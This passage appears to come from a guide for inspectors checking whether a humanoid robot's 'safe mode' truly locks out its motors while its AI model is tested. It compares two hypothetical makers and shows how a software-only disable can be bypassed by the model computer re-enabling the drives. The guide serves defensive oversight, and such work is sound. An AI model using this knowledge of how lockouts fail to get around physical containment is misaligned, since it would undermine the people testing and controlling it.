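| Loss-of-model test | What the robot does when its model or network link fails | A promise that the service is reliable |
| List of open channels | Each channel open in safe mode, and an outside recording that shows the rest are closed | A screenshot of the settings |
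| Release log | Who released the robot, when, on what criteria, and any failed attempts | A file that the model computer can edit |
| Legal file | The laws and standard editions the maker has applied, and a risk assessment that includes testing under lockout | A certificate for another task |

The inspector should start with the circuit diagram. If it shows that only software keeps the motors off, the inspector can stop there and ask for a different lock. The write-path trace is usually the hardest document to get, because many makers have never produced one. An inspector can make a rough trace in an afternoon with the diagram and the help of an engineer who knows the robot.

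### Two makers' claims

Suppose two makers offer humanoids much like the example robot. Maker A claims, "With the key removed, no software can power the motors. The AI computer stays on."

The circuit diagram shows key contacts in the STO and contactor wires, and a separate supply for the computer. The calculated rate of dangerous failures is 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is in the band for performance level e, but Maker A claims only level d because nobody has assessed the circuit's structure against level e. The trace includes the charger socket, which can't feed the drives while the contactors are open because it is on their battery side.

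The inspector sees in the software record that the safety controller was updated on 10 March, after the lock test on 3 March. The design is sound, but nobody has tested this robot's lock with its current software. The team repeats the test, which takes less than an hour, and the robot passes. The inspector accepts the claim for motion only, because Maker A has promised nothing about the robot's speech or network access.

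Maker B claims, "Safe mode disables all 30 joints within 10 ms. Our drives are certified to performance level e." The certificate is genuine, and the joints do go slack within 10 ms.

Maker B's circuit diagram shows both safe torque off (STO) inputs on every drive wired permanently to 24 V, so the certified function can never act. Safe mode is an ordinary disable message sent by the computer that runs the model. Maker B also supplies a record of 500 hours in safe mode without any movement, but this shows only that the motors stay off when they receive no command to start.

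The inspector has the robot seated in a cradle, clears the area and puts the robot into safe mode. The inspector then sends an enable command from the model computer, followed by a command to move one wrist by 1°. The wrist moves, so safe mode does not qualify as a lockout.

Maker B could fix the robot by connecting the STO inputs to a safety controller with a key switch and adding contactors. It still couldn't advertise level e for the whole robot based on the drive certificate, because the failure rates of all thirty drives add up. Until the work is done, a team testing this robot's model should disconnect the battery, lock away the connector and run the computer from a bench supply that can't reach the drives.
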